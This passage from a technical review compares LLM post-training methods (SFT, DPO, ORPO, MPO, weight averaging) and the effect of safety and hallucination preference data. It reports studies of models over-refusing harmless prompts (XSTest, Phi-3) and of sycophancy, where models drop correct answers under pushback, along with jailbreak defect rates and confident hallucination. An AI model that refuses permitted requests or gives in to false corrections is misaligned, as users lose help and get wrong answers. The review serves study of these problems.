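Most of STAGE's lead comes from two scores on OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark. Without them, training the Qwen model on all 15 objectives from the start does slightly better than STAGE (40.7 against 40.3), and STAGE's lead for the Llama model shrinks to 1.1 points. Tong and colleagues ran each method once.

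SPO's collapse is hard to interpret. The experiment had no separate preference data for each quality, so it used training data divided by source as a substitute, and SPO's original tests had used at most four stages. The experiment also didn't track how each objective's score changed after later objectives were added. The average scores suggest that adding objectives gradually can reduce over-refusal, but they can't show how much forgetting this prevents.

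## Is a separate supervised stage needed, or can the stages be merged?

DPO is a poor way to teach a format that the chosen and rejected answers share, because whatever they have in common largely cancels out. It also starts from the reference model's existing behaviour. If a pretrained model writes the right kind of answer once in a million attempts, making that answer a thousand times more likely still leaves it at one in a thousand. SFT trains on the answer directly, so it can teach the format and make the model more likely to write answers like those DPO will compare.

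To keep people's preferences private, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains equally on the chosen and rejected answers during SFT. The model learns the subject matter and the expected format at this stage, but it can't learn which answers people preferred. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) describes a similar split between the stages for models that predict users' reactions to recommendations, where SFT teaches format and vocabulary and DPO improves the decisions.

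### SFT only, DPO only and both

A model can learn a simple enough task without SFT. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong label.

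| Training | Passes over the data at the best checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT only | 9 | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 7 | 89.46% |
| Short SFT, then DPO | 3 + 9 | 89.77% |
| Long SFT, then DPO | 9 + 5 | 90.05% |

The scores span less than 0.6 points, each version had one run, and the best version also trained for longest.

DPO could replace SFT here because the two losses are almost the same. Let d be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the correct label is σ(d), so the SFT loss is −log σ(d). Feng and Yang give a DPO loss with no reference model, −log σ(βd). The two losses differ only in the factor β, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where the model has to write a long answer.

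In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ programs. To score, the model had to identify the flaw in a vulnerable program and recognise that the patched version no longer had it. SFT raised the score from 7.5% to 15.0%, and DPO then raised it to 16.9%. Replacing DPO with GRPO gave 21.1%, but GRPO used about 384 GPU-hours, compared with about 16 for all the SFT and preference runs.

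Li and colleagues didn't test DPO without SFT, but they did vary the amount of SFT. DPO scored a relative 35% higher after five passes of SFT than after one. Its preference pairs came from the SFT model's own answers, so a better SFT model may also have supplied better pairs. GRPO did much worse without any SFT, but its score was 9% lower after five passes than after three. The researchers think that too much SFT made the model explore fewer lines of reasoning. The best SFT checkpoint therefore depends on which training method follows.

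### Dividing a fixed data budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics, using up to 20,000 examples. SFT alone worked best below about 1,000 examples. With more examples, it was usually better to use a larger share for preference training. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

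Skipping SFT entirely worked badly, especially in mathematics. Applying DPO directly to the pretrained models improved the smaller ones little or not at all. The larger ones eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but gained only modestly in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT first improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each of several Llama models to find out why. The pretrained model often replied with a word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step. DPO alone produced some reasoning, but not in the required format and without much gain in accuracy. A little SFT fixed the format. The researchers attribute DPO's limited effect to its penalty for moving away from the reference model. Lowering β, which weakens that penalty, helped only slightly, so the cancellation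 of shared features probably matters too.

For the mathematics test, the SFT training questions came from GSM8K, the same benchmark as the test questions, while the questions for the preference pairs came from a Tülu 3 dataset. This advantage may exaggerate the benefit of SFT, although it wouldn't explain why DPO failed to teach the format.

The best split between SFT and preference data also depends on their prices. Using GPT-4o, the researchers paid about $0.0023 for each SFT answer and $0.0011 for each preference judgement. The estimated costs of human work were proportionally closer, at $0.50–1.00 and $0.67. At most of the price ratios they simulated, it was best to do some SFT first and then spend the rest of the budget on preferences. These budgets cover only data. Equal numbers of SFT and DPO examples don't require equal compute, because each DPO example contains two answers and the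 reference model has to process both as well.

### The case against training in sequence

A model that needs both supervised fine-tuning and preference learning doesn't necessarily need to finish one before starting the other. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that optimising one loss and then the other can miss parameters that do well on both.

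A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose the DPO loss is (a − b)² and the SFT loss is a², so both are zero when a and b are zero. Training starts at a = 2 and b = 0. DPO moves the parameters to (1, 1), where its loss is zero. SFT then lowers a to 0 and leaves b unchanged, so training ends at (0, 1). The SFT loss is now zero, but the DPO loss has risen to 1. Another round of both would end at (0, 0.5), and frequent switching would approach (0, 0), where both losses are zero.

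Fernando and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified language model. It represents each prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers φ of bounded size, and training changes only the weights θ:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x}\big)$$

They measure success by the combined loss λ·DPO + (1 − λ)·SFT, where λ sets the weight of DPO. They show that on some datasets, the combined loss from sequential training stays a fixed distance above the best possible value for any λ between 0 and 1, however long the two stages last.

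The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. It also uses specially constructed data, so it shows only that the problem can occur. And it assumes that a low final SFT loss matters, but a developer who uses SFT only to prepare a model for DPO may not care if that loss rises again. In Olmo 3, after all, further SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse, while DPO improved it.

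They propose two ways to train on both losses together:

- ALRIGHT picks one loss at random for each update, choosing DPO with probability λ. In the simplified model, its expected combined loss approaches the best possible value.
- MAXRIGHT updates whichever loss is further from its own best value, after weighting by λ. This requires an estimate of each best value, which takes extra training runs, though a developer can reuse the estimates for other values of λ.

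The researchers tested both on Llama 3 8B. They used human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness for DPO, and for SFT they used GPT-4's answers to instructions. They also tried "Mix", which computes both losses at every step. The table averages their results over three settings of λ, or the equivalent division of training time.

| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sequential | 72.9 | 60.7 |
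| Mix | 73.0 | 84.8 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.3 | 87.1 |
| MAXRIGHT | 73.3 | 85.5 |

Win rate improves substantially, by up to 31 points in one setting, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the models' answers against those in the preference dataset. The MMLU gains are small and inconsistent, and each new method scored below sequential training in one of the three settings. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training, whereas the alternating methods added little time. That makes this an unusually fair comparison of merged and separate training, but the sequential baseline doesn't seem to have included a gentler second stage, which might have caused less forgetting.

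### ORPO's single loss

ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues that puts a preference penalty into SFT itself, has this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

P is an average probability per token, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. Lowering the rejected answer's P to 0.2 would cut the penalty to 0.22. The loss doesn't use a reference model, so the developer doesn't need to keep a frozen copy of the model in memory.

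In the code-security experiment, ORPO reached 15.1%, barely above SFT and below DPO's 16.9%. But Li and colleagues started ORPO from an SFT checkpoint, so they didn't test whether it can replace the SFT stage. They also trained ORPO on a stronger model's answers and DPO on the SFT model's own. ORPO did beat DPO when both followed a single pass of SFT, which makes sense because ORPO continues SFT as it learns preferences.

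### Adding an SFT term to DPO

A less drastic way to merge the stages is to keep DPO's reference model and add an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Thomson's developers did this when they left out a standalone SFT stage. DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, and the added loss counters that effect.

Once a chosen answer's probability starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. In experiments reported in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first pass over the data kept falling through the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the two answers as an important cause. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of a similar chosen answer.

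The SFT term adds a constant upward push. If both losses average over tokens and the term has weight λ, an update pushes on the two answers' average log-probabilities with these strengths:

$$\text{chosen: } +\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\lambda, \qquad \text{rejected: } -\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

where m is the reward margin. With β and λ both at 0.5, the upward push starts three times as strong as the downward one. By a margin of 3, it is about 22 times as strong, because the DPO part has faded and the SFT part hasn't.

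Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used these settings to train Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings. The chosen answers' probability stayed about level, and the fall in the rejected answers' probability accounted for at least 96% of the margin. The SFT term should have this effect, but Yuan didn't run a version without it.

Protecting the chosen answers didn't prevent damage elsewhere, and a developer who tracked only those answers' probability would have missed it. Averaged over eight training runs, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points at extracting details from a filing and by 3.5 points at writing requests to a search tool. But accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Most of the pairs favoured long analytical answers, and none involved the category labels. Partway through training, the model gave an invalid label nearly 20% of the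 time, often inventing one such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2".

### Mixed preference optimisation

The most detailed comparison of these losses comes from models that read images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that plain DPO often made InternVL2-8B repeat itself or write gibberish. They developed mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which adds three losses:

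$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The quality loss comes from BCO, which gives each answer a reward equal to β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model. The loss pushes the chosen answer's reward above a running average of recent rewards and the rejected answer's below it. This separately trains the model to keep the chosen answer probable.

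The ablation used M3CoT, a benchmark of image-based questions that require several steps of reasoning. The researchers trained on its training and validation questions, then tested each model with and without written reasoning.

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| ORPO | 66.6 | 73.9 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| DPO + SFT term | 76.4 | 78.9 |
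| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| BCO + SFT term | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| DPO + BCO | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| MPO | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Adding the SFT term to DPO raised the score with reasoning by 6.2 points. It also reduced the share of answers without a readable result from 16.4% to 0.4%, so part of the gain may just come from finishing the answer properly. (MPO's rate was 0.3%.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the SFT term is crucial for reasoning. This is true for DPO, but BCO did just as well without it, and DPO plus BCO reached 78.5 without an SFT term. Supporting the chosen answer may be what matters, and SFT is only one way to do it. MPO's lead of 0.2 points over DPO with an SFT term is too small to justify a third loss. When Wang and colleagues trained on their full set of about 3 million pairs, MPO scored higher on MathVista (67.0 against 66.4) but lower on M3CoT (79.2 against 80.4).

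ORPO's weaker result suggests that the reference model is worth the memory it uses. So does the result of a DPO variant that updated the reference every few steps and scored only 66.8 with reasoning. Because InternVL2-8B had already been through instruction training, the comparison shows that an SFT term improves a later preference stage, but not whether MPO or ORPO could turn a pretrained model into an assistant in a single stage.

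### Averaging checkpoints from different stages

Developers can also run the stages separately and merge the results. Weight averaging takes two or more checkpoints and averages each parameter across them. With an SFT checkpoint and a later preference-trained one, the result is

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{SFT}} + w\,(\theta_{\text{pref}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

so w controls how much of the preference stage's change survives. A w of 0.2 keeps a fifth of the movement in the parameters. The behaviour needn't change in the same proportion, but preference training usually moves the parameters so little that a blend has a good chance of working.

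EngGPT2, an Italian and English model with 16 billion parameters, went through SFT and then a variant of DPO. Like Olmo 3, it was trained on pairs of answers by a large and a small Qwen3 model. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (*EngGPT2*, 2026) saved 16 checkpoints during this training and averaged the SFT checkpoint with two to six of the others. They followed SmolLM3, a small open model whose developers merged checkpoints to combine behaviours from different points in training.

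They tried giving the later checkpoints small equal weights, large equal weights, and weights that rose or fell through the run. The results were broadly similar. A version with small equal weights, in which the SFT checkpoint had the most weight, did slightly better, so they released it.

Preference training clearly improved the scores. MMLU-Pro barely moved during SFT (50.4 to 50.7) but rose to 57.3 in the preference stage. AIME 2026 rose from 47 to 53 during SFT and to 70 in the preference stage, though with 30 questions the SFT gain is only two more correct answers. These figures don't separate the effect of averaging from that of the training before it. Since the choice of weights made so little difference, averaging was probably a minor refinement here.

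### When is merging worth it?

Among the ways to merge stages, ORPO avoids storing and running a reference model. Alternating updates let a developer train on both objectives in one run for almost no extra time. Adding an SFT term to DPO takes very little extra computation, because DPO already computes the chosen answer's log-probability. Model averaging requires no further training, only enough testing to choose the averaging weights.

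The evidence for adding an SFT term to DPO is the strongest, because the image-model ablation compared DPO with and without the term on the same pairs. Joint training has the fairest comparison with separate stages, but that comparison used one main preference dataset and a sequential baseline that may have been easy to beat. The ORPO tests covered here all started from a model that had already been through SFT, so they don't show what a developer would lose by dropping that stage.

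Separate stages have practical advantages that these scores don't measure. An SFT checkpoint can generate its own answers for the preference pairs, whereas a fully merged run needs all its pairs before training starts, unless it generates new ones along the way. The developer can also test the checkpoint, so if accuracy on a task such as sorting questions collapses during DPO, they can see when it happened, change the pairs and rerun only that stage.

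## What does safety data in preference training change?

A model should decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, including those that merely sound dangerous. Safety pairs can train either behaviour. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is a refusal or a safe alternative, and the rejected answer does what the user asked. For a harmless prompt, the chosen answer helps and the rejected answer is a needless refusal.

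Developers also need harmless prompts, because a model could fit a dataset of only harmful prompts by refusing everything. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), Llama 3 8B refused practically every harmless test prompt after ten SFT updates on refusals alone (320 examples), up from about 10% before. With 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals in the data, it refused 26% of the harmless prompts and 93% of the harmful ones.

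Developers also have to stop the model from learning the wrong difference between the two answers. Refusals are often short, for example, so the model could learn to prefer brevity. For LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, a judge scored several answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 5, and the developers paired the best with the worst. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point, and if neither was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers compared refusals written by people with refusals that the SFT model wrote when instructed to by a system prompt, and chose the model's refusals.

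Safety data is usually a small part of the preference data. It makes up about 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts (6%) for Olmo 3's Think models and 11% of the data for Apertus 1.5. The published shares for phi-4's two stages are 1.2% and 5.2%, but these also include "unknown" data, so the safety shares are smaller.

### Microsoft's repair cycle

Microsoft developed its approach to safety data on the Phi-3 models, which came out in 2024 with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a cycle that the company repeated several times:

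1. Collect or write safety data.
2. Mix it with the other post-training data, then run SFT and DPO.
3. Test the resulting models for safety and general quality, and pick a candidate.
4. Have an independent team inside Microsoft try to get harmful content out of it.
5. Identify the weaknesses, then write new data to address them.

Each new dataset went into SFT or DPO, depending on where it worked better. After several cycles, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to the testing team's prompts. The team's findings had guided the repairs, so the improvement on unfamiliar prompts was probably smaller. The 75% figure also combines the effects of SFT and DPO. Determined users could still get some harmful content out of the models.

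After the repairs, the Phi-3 models still refused many harmless prompts, a problem known as over-refusal. On XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, the 7B model refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones. The 14B model refused 79.0% and 12.4%, respectively. Microsoft's researchers describe this as a familiar trade-off, but Meta's Llama 3 8B refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than the 14B model (81.5%) and far fewer of the harmless ones (2.4%).

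### Was phi-4 safer?

Microsoft tested phi-4 with simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the user and then rated the harm in the model's answers from 0 to 7. The defect rate is the share of conversations at or above a threshold, which was 1 for the first two tests below and 3 for the others. These are the rates in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*:

| Test | Three Phi-3 models | Phi-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
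| Jailbreak (getting around the safety training) | 0.107–0.117 | 0.073 |
| Reproducing protected books, news, recipes or songs | 0.251–0.260 | 0.121 |
| Summarising harmful content | 0.105–0.112 | 0.102 |
| Continuing harmful content | 0.003–0.010 | 0.036 |

Phi-4 did clearly better on the first two tests and worse on the last. It continued harmful content at a rate of 0.036, higher than the 0.026 of the original Mistral-7B, which refused only 4% of the harmful prompts on XSTest.

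These results can't show what the safety pairs contributed, because Phi-4 also had safety data in SFT and its pretraining data differed from Phi-3's. Microsoft also ran further rounds of safety training to fix problems the testing team found in a two-week exercise. The ablation of Phi-4's stages doesn't isolate the pairs' effect either, because it has no safety scores.

The comparison between generations may not be quite fair either. The defect rates for the 7B and 14B Phi-3 models match those in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* to three decimal places, so Microsoft probably reused them. That earlier test used GPT-4 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, and changing the judge can shift defect rates.

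### Preference training without safety pairs

Preference training without safety data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful prompts. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on SFT data that included refusals, then ran DPO on 60,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 32.2 percentage points, averaged over three benchmarks and three training runs. The drop was 11.7 points on AdvBench, whose requests are openly harmful, and 51.9 points on the harmful half of XSTest.

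This agrees with Bhandari and colleagues' finding that helpfulness training on HH-RLHF lowered the harmlessness margin. General pairs mostly reward helpful answers, and the model doesn't learn from them to make an exception for dangerous requests. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and a separate classifier gave the same result on 97–99% of the answers. Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers, since such a small model may comply without giving useful help.

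Much of the benefit of safety pairs in a preference stage may therefore come from preventing a loss of safety. If a developer adds them and the refusal rate doesn't change, they may still have helped, because the rate might have fallen without them.

### Adding safety pairs after SFT

Zbib and colleagues tested safety pairs by running DPO on the best SFT version of each model, using 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. Each harmful prompt was paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the harmless prompts, they tried two designs, one with two helpful answers of different quality and one with a helpful answer and a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

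| Model | SFT | DPO, two helpful answers | DPO, helpful answer over refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

DPO made the Qwen models more willing to answer all prompts and Llama less willing, but it did little to help the models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With the second design, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts narrowed for three of the four models and widened by only 1.8 points for the fourth.

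The second design made almost no difference to over-refusal in three models, and Llama refused slightly more harmless prompts with it. It should have reduced over-refusal more than the first design, since it penalises needless refusals directly. One likely reason it didn't is that the harmless prompts came from a general collection. Over-refusal usually occurs on questions that merely sound dangerous, such as some medical or legal ones, and a model learns little about these from pairs that favour helping with ordinary requests.

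Results from a single run can also be unreliable. Two Llama runs with the first design differed only in the order of the data file, which the training software reshuffled anyway, yet one refused 29.5% of the harmless prompts and the other 74.8%. Zbib and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of fragility. Some of the smaller differences in the table could also be due to chance.

### When DPO seems to fix over-refusal

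A study of Hausa, a West African language, appears to show a much better result. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, translated safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. People corrected 3,000 of the machine translations, and another 7,000 were left uncorrected. Gemini judged the model's answers.

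| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model learns to refuse fluently from SFT and learns when to refuse from DPO. They say the extra 7,000 pairs did not help because each pair compares two safe answers, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

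The table suggests another explanation, because after DPO both models score almost the same as the untrained one on all three measures. DPO may have undone the SFT, or a fault in the setup may have dropped the small set of added parameters that stored the SFT's changes. Every version also "refused" all 500 harmful prompts, even the untrained model, which often couldn't write coherent Hausa. DPO therefore had no harmful answers to prevent, so this test can't show whether it improves safety.

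DPO can also fail to teach a model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three DPO attempts on a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. One attempt used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected ones, and another used about 28,400 pairs from other developers. The team then turned to SFT on safety data. The model may have refused too rarely before DPO for the training to strengthen that behaviour.

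### How many safety pairs are enough?

The number of preference pairs needed seems to be in the low thousands, at least for small models. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares DPO runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, testing each trained model on prompts designed to suppress refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 25.0% of these prompts after training on 5,000 ordinary pairs, 24.0% after 1,000 high-quality pairs, and 28.8% after 500 high-quality pairs. Each figure comes from a single run, so the first two are effectively tied. On Llama-3.1-8B, a filtered set of 5,406 pairs beat the larger set it came from.

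The balance between harmful and harmless prompts matters as well as their total number. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tests 15 mixtures, with 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal. The researchers settled on 1,200 of each. For four of the five models Zbib and colleagues tested, the best SFT mixture had only 5% refusals. But Fanar 9B, an Arabic-focused model, refused only 79% of the harmful prompts with that mixture and did better with 20% refusals. The right ratio evidently depends on the model and the rest of the data, so a published ratio is only a starting point.

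Extra refinement may have little left to improve in a model that already has safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary DPO on safety pairs left three such models with harmful response rates at or near zero in five of nine tests, so presenting the pairs in a more careful order could make little difference in those tests. The largest change was on SorryBench, where Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 6.7% to 3.8%.

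### Who should write the answers?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that safety pairs work badly when the chosen answers come from a stronger model and the rejected ones come from the model in training. They put six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters through SFT, then ran DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts with answers from different sources. GPT-4o judged the models' responses to 100 harmful requests. The averages below are across the six models.

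| Source of the pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|
| Dataset's human-chosen answer over the model's own | 57% |
| Larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% |
| Best and worst from six similar models | 28% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% |
| Best and worst from all eleven models | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% |

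A reward model picked the best and worst answers. Each model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, and the gaps at the extremes are too large to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that when the chosen and rejected answers come from different models, the model being trained can lower its loss by imitating the style of the chosen answers, without learning anything about harm. When GPT-4o wrote all the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. This shortcut was much weaker when both answers came from the same model. To find which difference the model was exploiting, the researchers matched the answers' length, format or relevance, but the rate of harmful responses stayed between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% before. With only 100 test requests,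 those differences could easily be noise.

Labelling probably explains part of the result. In the three worst methods, nobody checked that the chosen answer was safer. If the model's own answer was already a good refusal, the pair trained the model to make that refusal less likely. The three methods that used a reward model are the fairest to compare, and their rates were 14%, 22% and 28%. The source of the answers still seems to matter, but much less than it appears to in the full table. Phi-4's judge-guided stage was closer to the reward-model methods than to the unchecked ones.

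The paper also reports that the source of the pairs hardly affects scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU. But those scores come from separate models trained on general pairs, so they don't show whether the safety pairs reduce general ability. Wang and colleagues' experiments leave that question open, as do the Arabic and Hausa studies.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

If a model can learn the difference between two writers instead of between good and bad answers, it may also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) found an example in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then pushed back with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." They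 measured sycophancy by how often the model then switched to a wrong answer.

The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through RLVR. Almost none of the preference data resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. Chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, as judged by a language model. When only one of the two answers accepted a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

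Blank and colleagues then trained separately on the two kinds of pairs in Olmo 3's preference data. The delta pairs, which set Qwen3 32B's answers against Qwen3 0.6B's, gave a rate of 35% on their own. The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When they swapped the labels on the delta pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%, far below its starting level.

### How neutral answers can carry a trait

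Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Given two answers, the probability that C wrote the first and R the second is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward that best explains the labels is how much more likely C is than R to write an answer. The formula doesn't include quality, so any habit that C has more often than R earns a reward, even if it never comes up in the training prompts. Qwen3 32B gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which corresponds to a reward of about 3.1 (the natural log of 22.5) for giving in.

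To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference methods, including ORPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised it less than half as much.

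The formula describes an ideal reward, but it can't explain how a model learns about pushback from prompts that contain none. The network must somehow generalise from many small differences between the teachers' answers. In line with this, removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the rise had little effect, while a random 75,000 delta pairs were enough to produce all of it.

These experiments don't fully rule out a simpler explanation, that DPO may teach the student to follow users more closely in general. Larger models are both more capable and more sycophantic, and several of the pushback messages are direct orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately." The test also counts only correct answers that become wrong, so it can't distinguish a model that rejects only mistaken pushback from one that resists all pushback. Pushing back on wrong answers too would show whether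 the reversed-label model, with its rate of 0.6%, ever accepts a valid correction.

To remedy this, Blank and colleagues suggest matching the sycophancy of the models that write the chosen and rejected answers. In practice, this means letting a judge choose from a large pool, as in Tülu 3. The official Tülu 3 8B model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced its pairs with delta pairs. Diluting the delta pairs helps little, since training on Olmo 3's mixture still produced a rate of 32%. Dropping them would lose some of the gain in mathematics, because they improved Olmo 3's mathematics more than the judged pairs did. Developers could also add pairs whose chosen answer politely stands by a correct fact, but Blank and colleagues don't report testing this.

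### Does safety training last?

Olmo 3's sycophancy lasted through RLVR, whereas its safety scores rose in some versions and fell in others. The effect of reinforcement learning on safety was clearer when Lu and colleagues used GRPO, with no safety objective, to teach their small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 16.9 points. The model had learned those refusals in SFT, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals learned through DPO would decline less.

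The obvious protection is to keep safety prompts in every later stage, as Microsoft did in both SFT and DPO. Safety training can also start earlier. Lu and colleagues trained one version of their model on 500 million tokens of safety text at the end of pretraining, with descriptions of harmful requests and critiques of unsafe answers. After SFT, this version refused no more often than one trained on ordinary web text. But it lost 24.0 points during DPO, compared with 32.2 for the other version, and 6.1 during GRPO, compared with 16.9.

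The safety text had to come last, because most of the protection disappeared when web text followed it. The protection also shrank as the rest of pretraining grew. On a slightly different set of prompts, the protection during DPO was 9.1 points when the safety text followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, but about 0.5 points when it followed 4 trillion. The protected model also refused more harmless prompts and scored about 0.9 points lower on general benchmarks.

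In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models between pretraining and post-training on about 200 million tokens of text. The text treats safety questions and ordinary tasks in the same way, covering the user's goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences. For the 8B model, the rate of harmful answers fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, while the average score on general benchmarks rose from 70.3 to 77.1. Most of the safety gain remained after SFT and GRPO on general data alone. However, the safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so the results don't show how much over-refusal the training causes.

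Adding safety data even earlier, during pretraining, has mixed effects. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) finds that models are safest in ordinary use when the data is added partway through pretraining, and that a delayed start can also help models stay safe after later fine-tuning on harmless data. Adding it from the beginning worked better only with a method that checks for safety while the model writes its answer.

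## What does hallucination data in preference training change?

A model should also decline questions it can't answer, even harmless ones. When it answers them anyway, it often hallucinates, which here means giving a false answer with confidence. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

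The wording of an answer gives users little warning that the answer may be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and it can't do this reliably for a person whose birthday appears once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. A few thousand preference pairs can't supply all the missing facts, but they can change how the model responds when it lacks one.

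### Why judged preferences can reward hallucination

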